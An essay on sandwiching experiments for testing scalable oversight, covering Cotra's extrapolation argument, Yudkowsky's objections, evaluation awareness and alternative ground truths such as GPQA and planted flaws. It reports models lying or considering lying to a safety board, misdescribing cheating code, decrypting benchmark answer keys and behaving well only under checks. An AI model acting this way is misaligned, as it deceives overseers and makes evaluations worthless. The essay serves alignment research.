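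The cause of a failure is a better guide to a technique's prospects than the score. If judges went wrong because they stopped too early or the honest side overlooked a quotation, better overseers and debaters could fix it. If they went wrong because they could not check a plausible claim, a stronger model will probably make things worse, since it can make more such claims and support them better. The number of attempts matters too. Parrish and colleagues tried only one round of arguments and then two. If a technique kept failing through many revisions, even with skilled judges and with the experts' verdicts available after each attempt, that would be a much worse sign.

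## From the experiment to models beyond every expert

Suppose a technique succeeds, and non-experts who use it get work from a model that experts approve of. Developers would still want to know whether it will work on a model that no expert can check. In an appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra argued that it probably will. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. The technique used none of the experts' knowledge.
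2. It worked in several domains, and for overseers at several levels of ability.
3. Nothing relevant changes when a model goes from slightly worse than the best people at a task to slightly better.
4. So the technique should keep working.

Cotra was very unsure what supervision would look like once models surpass every expert, but she thought there was a good chance that the techniques would carry over. If they do, researchers can do most of the development now, while experts can still check the results.

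The argument has some force. The experts in a sandwiching experiment measure the outcome without affecting it, so the non-experts would have done exactly the same things if the experts had left before the scoring. Expert level isn't a special threshold for the non-experts either. Suppose laypeople score 55% unaided, the model could reach 88% and experts score 90%. If the next model could reach 92%, the gap between the laypeople and the model grows from 33 points to 37. A technique that works across a gap of 33 points will probably work across 37, although nobody will be able to confirm it.

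This reasoning assumes that no expert knowledge entered the experiment before the scoring, a condition few experiments have fully met. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### Several domains and several kinds of overseer

Wentworth's 80% prediction, that nobody would find a general solution without major conceptual progress, concerns the second premise. He had in mind progress on outer alignment, the problem of giving a system a training signal that rewards what people actually want. A good result on a single task would not count against his prediction. He still thought the experiments were valuable, because they might fail in ways that led to some of the missing concepts. Cotra thought that attempts to solve the problem could also move towards working algorithms.

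Wentworth's evidence came from ordinary business. In his contract example, the business owner is the non-expert, the lawyer is the model, and an owner who also knows the law is the expert. He gave two more cases that he had seen himself. A product designer who can't code gets worse software from an engineer than a designer who codes and knows the existing program does. A customer who knows nothing about mortgages probably gets a worse one than a customer who understands them, even if the salesman means well.

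These cases are good evidence that a non-expert with an adviser falls short of an expert. The adviser can still help, since most owners are surely better off with a lawyer than without one. But courts, opposing counsel and other lawyers can also read the contract, which gives some protection to a client who can't judge it. If a model were better than every expert, no person could judge its work in the same way, though other models perhaps could.

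Rohin Shah replied that AI might cheaply supply the equivalent of a year's legal study. He had in mind iterated amplification, a proposal in which a person answers a hard question with the help of many AI assistants, each working on a small part. The next generation of assistants then learns from the combined answers. Wentworth objected that many assistants thinking briefly are equivalent to one person thinking for a long time only if the problem can be split up.

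Another participant used house-hunting to show how such a split could work. One assistant looks at safety in a neighbourhood, another looks at prices there, and others combine the reports into a single recommendation for the buyer. This seems right for houses, but a contract is harder to divide. The harm may come from the way clause 4 interacts with clause 31, and an assistant that reads only one of those clauses would miss it. Supporters of the approach accepted that it depends on dividing the question of how good an AI system's proposed action is into manageable parts. Nobody in the discussion claimed to know that this is possible in general.

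The website experiment in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* resembles Wentworth's case of the designer and the engineer. With GPT-5 and the tree of questions, the final document met 75% of the user's intended requirements for core functions but only 56% of those for user experience design. An automated grader scored websites built from the tree's documents at 0.656, compared with 0.338 when the model had asked no questions. Better questions can therefore help a user convey much of what they want, but a good part still gets lost. The experiment covered only one domain.

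Results from other domains don't suggest a general technique either. Recchia and colleagues contrast the 2022 sandwiching result with other research on human-AI teams, where the benefits depend heavily on the task. Debate, for example, has worked much better when judges lacked only the text of a story than when they lacked knowledge of the subject. Part of the difficulty is that few people have tried sandwiching. A reader who reviewed Cotra's post 20 months later found that little such work had followed, and suspected that researchers had little incentive to handicap their own models to gain understanding.

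Cotra's requirement that a technique work for overseers at several levels of ability has received less attention, even though the extrapolation depends on it. The invented figures below are the final accuracies of two techniques when used with a model that could reach 88%.

| Overseers' background in the subject | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 62% |
| One introductory course | 85% | 74% |
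| A degree | 87% | 86% |

An experiment with graduates alone would find almost no difference between the techniques. But accuracy with technique B falls quickly as the gap between the model's knowledge and the overseers' grows. Once models pass the experts, everyone will know less than the model, so technique A is the one to extrapolate from.

The published results look more like technique B. Debate did not help the weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, and the smallest supervisors were almost useless on Burns and colleagues' chess puzzles. The overseers in both experiments were models, and people may behave differently, but there is no good evidence yet of a technique whose results barely depend on the overseer.

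### People who are easy to fool

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of Cotra's post in early 2021. He thought sandwiching was different from getting GPT-3 to use the medical knowledge it already had, and in some ways more ambitious. He described the task as building a system that does not fool people who are easy to fool, in a subject where people who are harder to fool can check the answers.

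His conditions were that the system must not yet be an artificial general intelligence and must not anticipate that the people who are hard to fool will check its work. He also warned against trying too many times or using too capable a system.

This restatement changes what a positive result means. In Cotra's version, the non-experts lack knowledge and a good technique makes up for it. Yudkowsky's version adds the problem that training a model to satisfy them will also favour answers that satisfy them when they shouldn't. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) speculates that this has already happened to some extent, and that current models try to appear successful in a fairly general way across domains, possibly at the expense of other aims. A milder view in the discussion under that post is that current systems do not choose their actions by modelling their training process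 to get a high reward from it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a small example from a test of whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on programming tasks. An automated grader had marked some solutions as cheating. After skimming them and reading the model's own account, peralice concluded that the grader must be faulty. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The model had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. Careful reading caught what skimming had missed, but it might not be enough with a model that is better than everyone at programming.

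Yudkowsky also objected directly to the idea that nothing relevant changes. A technique may have worked only because of some condition that held during the experiment, and he gave three possible examples:

- The system may have been too weak to model human psychology in detail. A stronger one could work out what a particular supervisor finds convincing.
- The researchers may have applied only a little optimization. Too much of it made Stiennon and colleagues' summaries worse.
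- The system may have faced the same kind of situation in training and in testing. A very capable system could change its surroundings enough that this is no longer true.

He didn't think this made the experiments useless. He wanted researchers to list the conditions that had held in an experiment and might have been necessary for its success, so that nobody mistook that success for a solution to the whole problem.

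None of these conditions has to fail exactly at expert level. A model could become good at persuading people while it still knows less medicine than a doctor, and doctors would then notice that the non-experts were accepting bad advice. This favours sandwiching, because it gives researchers a chance to see a technique fail while experts can still detect the failure. The exception is the condition about anticipating the checkers, because a model that behaves well only when somebody can catch it may change its behaviour once nobody can.

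### Good behaviour that lasts as long as the checking

That exception is a version of the treacherous turn, the first objection Cotra raised to her own proposal. In a sandwiching experiment, a model that was waiting to turn on its overseers would give the non-experts excellent help, and the experts would approve of the result. The scores would all be correct, but they wouldn't predict what the model does later.

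Cotra hoped that milder forms of treachery would come first, and suggested looking for them in the domains where they were most likely. She also answered that no equally practical research addressed the problem more directly, and that only some of the conceptual work even aimed at a lasting solution. Finally, she thought a significant share of the risk from advanced AI came from more ordinary training failures and avoidable mistakes rather than from treachery, and her projects were better suited to preventing those.

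This is a good reason to fund sandwiching research, but it doesn't fix the argument for extrapolating from it. If a model's good behaviour depends on experts being present, then something relevant does change when experts can no longer check its work.

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra argued that the easiest way to build transformative AI, training a powerful model on many tasks with human feedback, would probably end in an AI takeover. A reader asked whether she had given up on sandwiching, since the projects she had proposed looked rather similar to this kind of training. She replied that she was "still fairly optimistic about sandwiching", and that the essay had deliberately assumed naive safety efforts and she expected to discuss more promising ones later. She thought careful versions of debate, amplification and related techniques could make a significant difference,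 and that researchers could test them through something like sandwiching. Her optimism was therefore about sandwiching as a way to test techniques, and she did not repeat the stronger claim that a technique that passes will keep working.

### Models that recognise tests

Yudkowsky's condition probably held in 2022. Nothing in Bowman and colleagues' account suggests that their chat assistant worked out that somebody would compare its answers with a key. That assumption is much less safe for later models.

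Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception came partly from recognising that it was being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly as much as American models within a few months.

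Anthropic has tried to measure whether this awareness affects what a model does. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during an audit conversation, and a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activity links awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might take a harmful request less seriously because nothing real is at stake.

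The evidence closest to Yudkowsky's condition comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. Metagaming means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model. The researchers studied o3 during a stage of training aimed only at capability. This stage included no alignment tests, but the share of alignment-test samples in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

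In one of their scenarios, the model fills in a private survey that determines what powers it gets later. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrade if they look too power-seeking. In one sample, the model reasoned that it could lie because the board apparently couldn't check the copy. It then considered that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions and penalise any change. In an impossible programming task, it considered whether hidden tests would detect its workaround for the requirements. In both cases the model anticipated a checker that nobody had mentioned, which Yudkowsky's condition excludes.

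Later alignment training did not reliably remove this reasoning. On the impossible programming task, the share of samples containing it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a scenario about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model in the second scenario had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had just stopped writing down its earlier ones. A sandwiching experiment would face the same ambiguity if it relied on the model's written reasoning to show that the model expected no experts.

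Anticipating a check matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in the middle of long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well just to pass. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results a lot, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct.

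In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, this comparison used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They may also be compatible with those of Hsu and Arnesen, because the added sentence told the model both that the environment was part of a benchmark and roughly what the benchmark measured.

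For sandwiching, the model's most important belief is therefore probably about who will judge its answers and by what standard. Researchers could test this by telling the model in half of the sessions that specialists will review every answer, and in the other half that nobody will be able to, and then comparing how often it misleads the non-experts. If the rates differ, the result with experts in the background is a poor guide to how the model behaves when no expert can check its answers. Equal rates would be encouraging, but the model may not have believed what it was told.

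There are also ways to make Yudkowsky's condition true again. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing specific information about training environments, tests and oversight from the text that potentially dangerous models learn from. By now that text could easily include descriptions of sandwiching and its hidden experts. Cam is confident that filtering would help somewhat, but so far bases this mostly on intuition and conceptual argument. Filtering also wouldn't stop a model from working out that an odd question with four answer options probably has an answer key.

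A model may even find the answer key itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the stored answers. An experiment that scores people against published answers, like the one in 2022, would be worthless if the assistant could look them up, because the non-experts would appear to be supervising the model very well whether or not they were.

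Cotra expected milder forms of treachery to come first, and that now looks fairly accurate. Models have considered lying to a safety board and have behaved differently when told about a test, and researchers could study this in systems that people can still check. The continuity argument looks weaker, because it now needs evidence that a model's honesty doesn't depend on the checkers.

### Small and large extrapolations

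Even if a model behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking, Cotra's argument covers only the step from models slightly worse than the best people to models slightly better. It gives much less support to a jump from slightly worse to vastly better.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to think about the difference. They treat oversight as a game between unequal players and give each player an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, for its skill at that particular game. In the standard Elo formula, an overseer whose score is D points lower wins with probability

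P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

An overseer who is 100 points behind wins 36% of the time. If the model gains another 20 points, this falls to 33%. If it gains 300 instead, it falls to 9%. The win rate doesn't drop suddenly when the model passes the best human expert, which agrees with Cotra's premise. But a technique can lose only a little with each small gain in the model's ability and still become useless after enough of them.

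Oversight also depends on how skill at the game varies with general ability, which Engels and colleagues model as a sloping line with a flat stretch at each end. On the lower stretch, a player is too weak for extra intelligence to help, and on the upper one it already plays as well as it can. Further progress in the model therefore makes the overseer's job harder while the model is on the slope, but does little harm once it reaches the upper stretch. Engels and colleagues tested the framework on a version of the game Nim and then applied it to four oversight games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code.

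They also studied splitting one large extrapolation into several small ones. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This keeps each gap small but adds steps that can fail. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all ten steps in a chain succeed only about 60% of the time. A failure may also go unnoticed, and then every later step depends on an untrustworthy overseer.

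How useful the small extrapolation is depends on how long models stay close to expert level. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that this period tends to be short. Within a year, Go AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and was far better than any person after three days. Similarly fast progress in medicine or law would leave little time to use a technique tested on models just below expert level.

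Go may be a misleading example, however, because a program can learn it without human feedback. Progress may be slower on tasks that depend on human judgment, because the people who supply the judgments limit the model. But if so, a successful oversight technique would speed up progress and shorten the time during which the evidence for it is a useful guide.

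## When the model is already better than the experts

Sandwiching requires a model that does worse than the experts (M < E), but leading models now do better than the experts on some of the tests that researchers built to study scalable oversight. The best-known example is GPQA, a 2023 set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

### GPQA

According to the benchmark catalogue LabIndex, GPQA was intended for scalable oversight experiments, which needed questions that experts could answer and other people could not, even with a search engine. Experts wrote four-option questions in their own fields, and other experts in the same fields got 65% of them right. Skilled non-experts got only 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The non-experts had unrestricted web access and large bonuses for correct answers, and spent an average of more than 35 minutes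 on each question.

The creators' best system, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. So in 2023 the model fell between the two groups, as sandwiching requires: five points above the non-experts and well below the experts.

The 65% figure slightly understates the experts' ability. In a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with a question's writer, the expert described their own mistake in comments, according to a post by GPQA's lead author on an NYU site. Discounting those mistakes raises agreement to 74%. Most tests of models use Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. For each of these, either both experts agreed with the writer, or one did and the other had made a clear mistake, and at most one of three non-experts answered correctly.

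Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists scores for 138 models, but the company no longer runs the test on new ones because scores have levelled off near the top. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first.

| Who answered | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | All | 34% |
| Experts in the field | All | 65% |
| Experts in the field | Diamond | 81.3% |
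| GPT-3.5 | Diamond | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | Diamond | 50.3% |
| o3 | Diamond | 84.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Diamond | 96.3% |

Artificial Analysis shows the experts' 65% next to the models' Diamond scores, which makes the models' lead look too large. The fairer comparison is with the experts' 81.3% on Diamond, which 65 of Vals AI's 138 models beat. But new experts would probably score lower than 81.3%, because questions were chosen for Diamond partly on whether the original experts had answered them correctly.

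At this level, mistakes in the answer key matter about as much as mistakes by the model. LabIndex cites an estimate that 5% to 10% of the questions are invalid. A model that answered every valid question correctly and matched the key by luck on a quarter of the invalid ones would score between 92.5% and 96.25%, so GPT-6 Astra may have no real mistakes left to correct.

GPQA's lead author argues that once models pass the level at which experts agree, further gains increasingly come from predicting the question writers' mistakes. This is possible because a faulty question can still have a recognisable intended answer. One physics question contained a wrong term and a wrong formula, but a physicist who contacted the author could still tell that the listed answer was correct.

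Other answer keys are worse. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question when that exam was made. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on a school mathematics test after researchers revised 88 flawed questions, about 5% of the test.

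### What stops working

When the model is better than the experts, the experts' answers are a poor standard for judging it. Suppose the model is right on 96% of questions, an expert is right on 81%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 22% of questions, and the model will be right in 83% of those disagreements. If we treat the expert's answers as the ground truth, most of the model's apparent mistakes will actually be the expert's mistakes.

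The share of the gap closed also stops making sense. With the same figures, a team that scores 90% does worse than the model alone, but the formula gives (90 − 96) / (81 − 96), or 40%. A team that beats the model with 98% gets −13%.

Accepting every answer the model gives may also produce higher average accuracy than any available oversight technique. To improve on a model that is right 96% of the time, people must correct its wrong answers at more than 24 times the rate at which they spoil its right ones. On 200 questions, the model makes eight mistakes, and people who correct all eight will still do worse than the model if they spoil 5% of its 192 right answers. The participants who questioned GPT-3.5 corrected wrong answers at about twice the rate at which they spoiled right ones.

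This is a good reason to stop using average accuracy as the main measure, but not to stop overseeing the model. An average counts a harmless slip and a deliberate, dangerous falsehood equally. If one of the eight mistakes could kill a patient, it may be worth rejecting a few right answers to catch it. Researchers can report how many wrong answers people catch and how many right ones they reject, or use a task in which the adviser argues for wrong answers half the time. GPQA would still work for such a task because its answer key is still far more accurate than the non-experts.

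### A diagnosis study with generalist doctors

The gap looks even larger in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The company's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right on 80% and physicians on 47%.

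But the physicians were generalists, as Revell reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026). A generalist diagnosing a rare tumour is closer to the non-expert in a sandwiching experiment than to the expert. The study shows that the system beats capable doctors outside their specialities, but a specialist in the right field, or several working together, might still do better.

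*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, turned 304 published cases into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system started with two or three sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, and a language model with the case file supplied the results. In that version, physicians with a median of 12 years' experience were right 20% of the time, and the best form of Microsoft's system was right 85.5% of the time. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without Microsoft's additions, so the underlying model accounted for most of the lead.

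EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show how patients would fare and that a hospital study is planned. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency department cases.

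### Solving a case and checking the answer

The physicians in Microsoft's study did much worse than the system at diagnosis, but other physicians could still grade its answers. Nori and colleagues used a language model to compare each proposed diagnosis with the published one, then had in-house physicians independently grade 112 of them. The in-house physicians and the grading model agreed on all but five, and in four of those the physicians thought the model had been too strict.

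The graders had to decide whether, for example, "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus" described the same condition closely enough that treatment would be much the same. This is much easier than working out what was wrong with the patient, but only because somebody had already established the diagnosis. The same physicians might not have spotted a wrong diagnosis without the published one to compare it with.

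An expert who does worse than the model at a task can still supply ground truth if the expert has something the model lacks or faces an easier job. The people who wrote up the published cases had the patient's full record, whereas the system started with a few sentences. The writer of a GPQA question could build it around a result they already knew. A mathematician may be able to follow a proof they could not have found. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' work.

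None of this helps if the expert has the same information as the model and no more time, and if recognising a right answer is no easier than finding one. An expert who is worse than the model at the task is then probably worse at checking answers too.

### Solutions with flaws that experts have marked

One way to give experts an advantage is to have them record the mistakes beforehand. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five collections of long solutions to problems in subjects including medicine, mathematics, programming and Lojban. Experts have confirmed that some of the solutions are correct and have marked or described the errors in most of the others. One collection contains 191 correct solutions to Diamond questions and 191 that experts deliberately wrote with flaws.

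An overseer reads a solution, decides whether it is sound and, if not, explains what is wrong with it. Someone who accepts every solution in the Diamond collection scores 50%, so deference is no longer the best strategy. The explanations also show whether people reject a solution for the right reason, which matters because someone who rejects a solution by luck is unlikely to repeat that success on harder problems.

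Answering questions and checking solutions are somewhat different skills for models too. OpenAI's o3 answers 84% of the Diamond questions correctly, but even the best model in this study identified the first error in only 69% of the flawed Diamond solutions. When programming arguments reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the best model identified the flaw in 40% of them and the human experts in 26%.

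Models now outperform individual experts on some checking tasks. On a set of medical solutions, the best model identified the marked error 80% of the time, while a single clinician did so 34% of the time. Several clinicians had produced the ground truth, and as a group they might do better than one working alone. The clinician's low score also suggests that experts would often describe these errors differently, which would make the ground truth less certain than it looks. Another model decided whether two descriptions matched, which is a further source of error.

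Testing with planted flaws keeps the non-experts and the hidden expert standard of ordinary sandwiching, but doesn't require experts to outperform the model. I expect it to be the most practical replacement on existing subjects, because the experts know where a planted flaw is no matter how capable the model becomes.

 The planted flaws may not resemble the errors of a model that is trying to deceive people, though, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge.

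### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Specialists who can each judge only one of the possible answers may also replace the missing experts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes a way to use them on questions where each possible answer falls in a different specialist's field. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the answer in that specialist's field is correct. A cardiologist, for example, says whether the patient has heart disease. A "yes" settles the question, and a "no" rules out one option.

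Random selection avoids the problem of experts ruling out whichever option is most obviously wrong. If the specialists rule out a share q of the model's answers to questions with K options, its estimated accuracy is again

A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

With five options and q = 5%, the estimate is 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80%.

Rulings give a less precise estimate than the same number of known answers. To match the precision of n fully known answers, researchers need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rulings, so the number needed grows with the number of options. In this example, 475 rulings give the same precision as 100 known answers. On a test that sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the estimate from rulings alone averaged 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from known answers, and varied widely between runs. Combining both kinds of label gave steadier results.

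Specialists also have to be very reliable when the model is very accurate. Suppose a model answers 96% of five-option questions correctly, and specialists wrongly reject the correct option in 3% of the cases where they are asked about it. The estimate of the model's accuracy then falls to about 93%. Nobody knows how often real specialists would make this mistake, because the researchers generated all the rulings from known answers.

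The procedure still relies on human experts for the score, and together they could know more than the model even if each knows less. Researchers could use it to measure the average accuracy of a team of non-experts and a model, but for most questions they could not tell whether the team's answer was right. That makes it hard to study which falsehoods people accept.

### Proofs that a program can check

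In mathematics, a program can replace the experts. A proof checker accepts a proof in a formal language only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking requires no mathematical insight, so the program can check a proof that no person could have found. Epoch AI recommends a related approach in its collection of open problems. People have tried and failed to solve these problems, but a program can evaluate a proposed solution.

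Cotra excluded tasks with an automatic training signal, but researchers could still use them for sandwiching if they hid the result of the automatic check until the end. In mathematics, non-experts would read an ordinary written proof, use a technique such as debate to decide whether it was sound, and only then learn whether a formal version had passed the check. Researchers could then compare the non-experts' judgments with a reliable standard, even if the model were better than every mathematician.

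Using a program to check formal proofs would replace the fuzzy task with mathematics, which has unusually clear standards. A technique that helps people find a faulty step in a proof may do little for health advice, where people often disagree about how much weight to give the evidence. The formal proof also has to match the written one. Someone might repair a mistake while translating the proof, or formalise a slightly different theorem, and the program would still accept the result.

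### Cotra's suggestions beyond sandwiching

Cotra expected models to eventually outperform the experts and suggested three ways to test oversight when that happens. Her example was a model that picks stocks better than any hedge fund analyst.

She proposed giving analysts and ordinary people the best available assistance. Each group would train a copy of the model, using the same AI assistants and the same methods for dividing up the work. If the assistance is good enough, the supervisors' expertise should hardly matter, and the two models should behave alike. This still compares more and less knowledgeable people, but the analysts no longer provide a standard known to be better than the model.

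A difference between the two models would show that the technique still depends on what its users know. Similar behaviour would be weaker evidence, because the same assistant could have misled both groups in the same way, making both models wrong. Using assistants from different developers might reduce this risk, but those assistants can still make the same mistakes.

She next suggested waiting. After a year, anyone can see which stocks went up, so researchers could train a second model with this hindsight and compare it with the one that people had supervised. This method needs no experts, and its ground truth is still better than the information available to the model when it made its prediction. But it is slow, and luck obscures the results. Researchers would need about 780 independent predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting that a stock-picker is right 55% of the time instead of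 50%.

Cotra thought hindsight was reasonable for research but worried about relying on it entirely to train very capable models. These models might eventually interfere with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure outcomes. Long before that, some outcomes would arrive too late to be useful, since a bad medical treatment, for example, may look fine for ten years.

Her third and most speculative suggestion was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Experts would examine how the model reaches its decisions, rather than the answers it gives, and judge whether it is really trying to pick the best stocks. This method does not produce an accuracy score.

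Cotra suggested practising on AlphaGo Zero by building tools that let professional Go players learn from the program's inner workings. Go is a good place to start because there is a quick test: if the players won more games after using the tools, they had probably learned something real. A hedge fund analyst who found a plausible explanation inside a stock-picking model would have no such test, and the explanation could mislead them as easily as the model's advice could.
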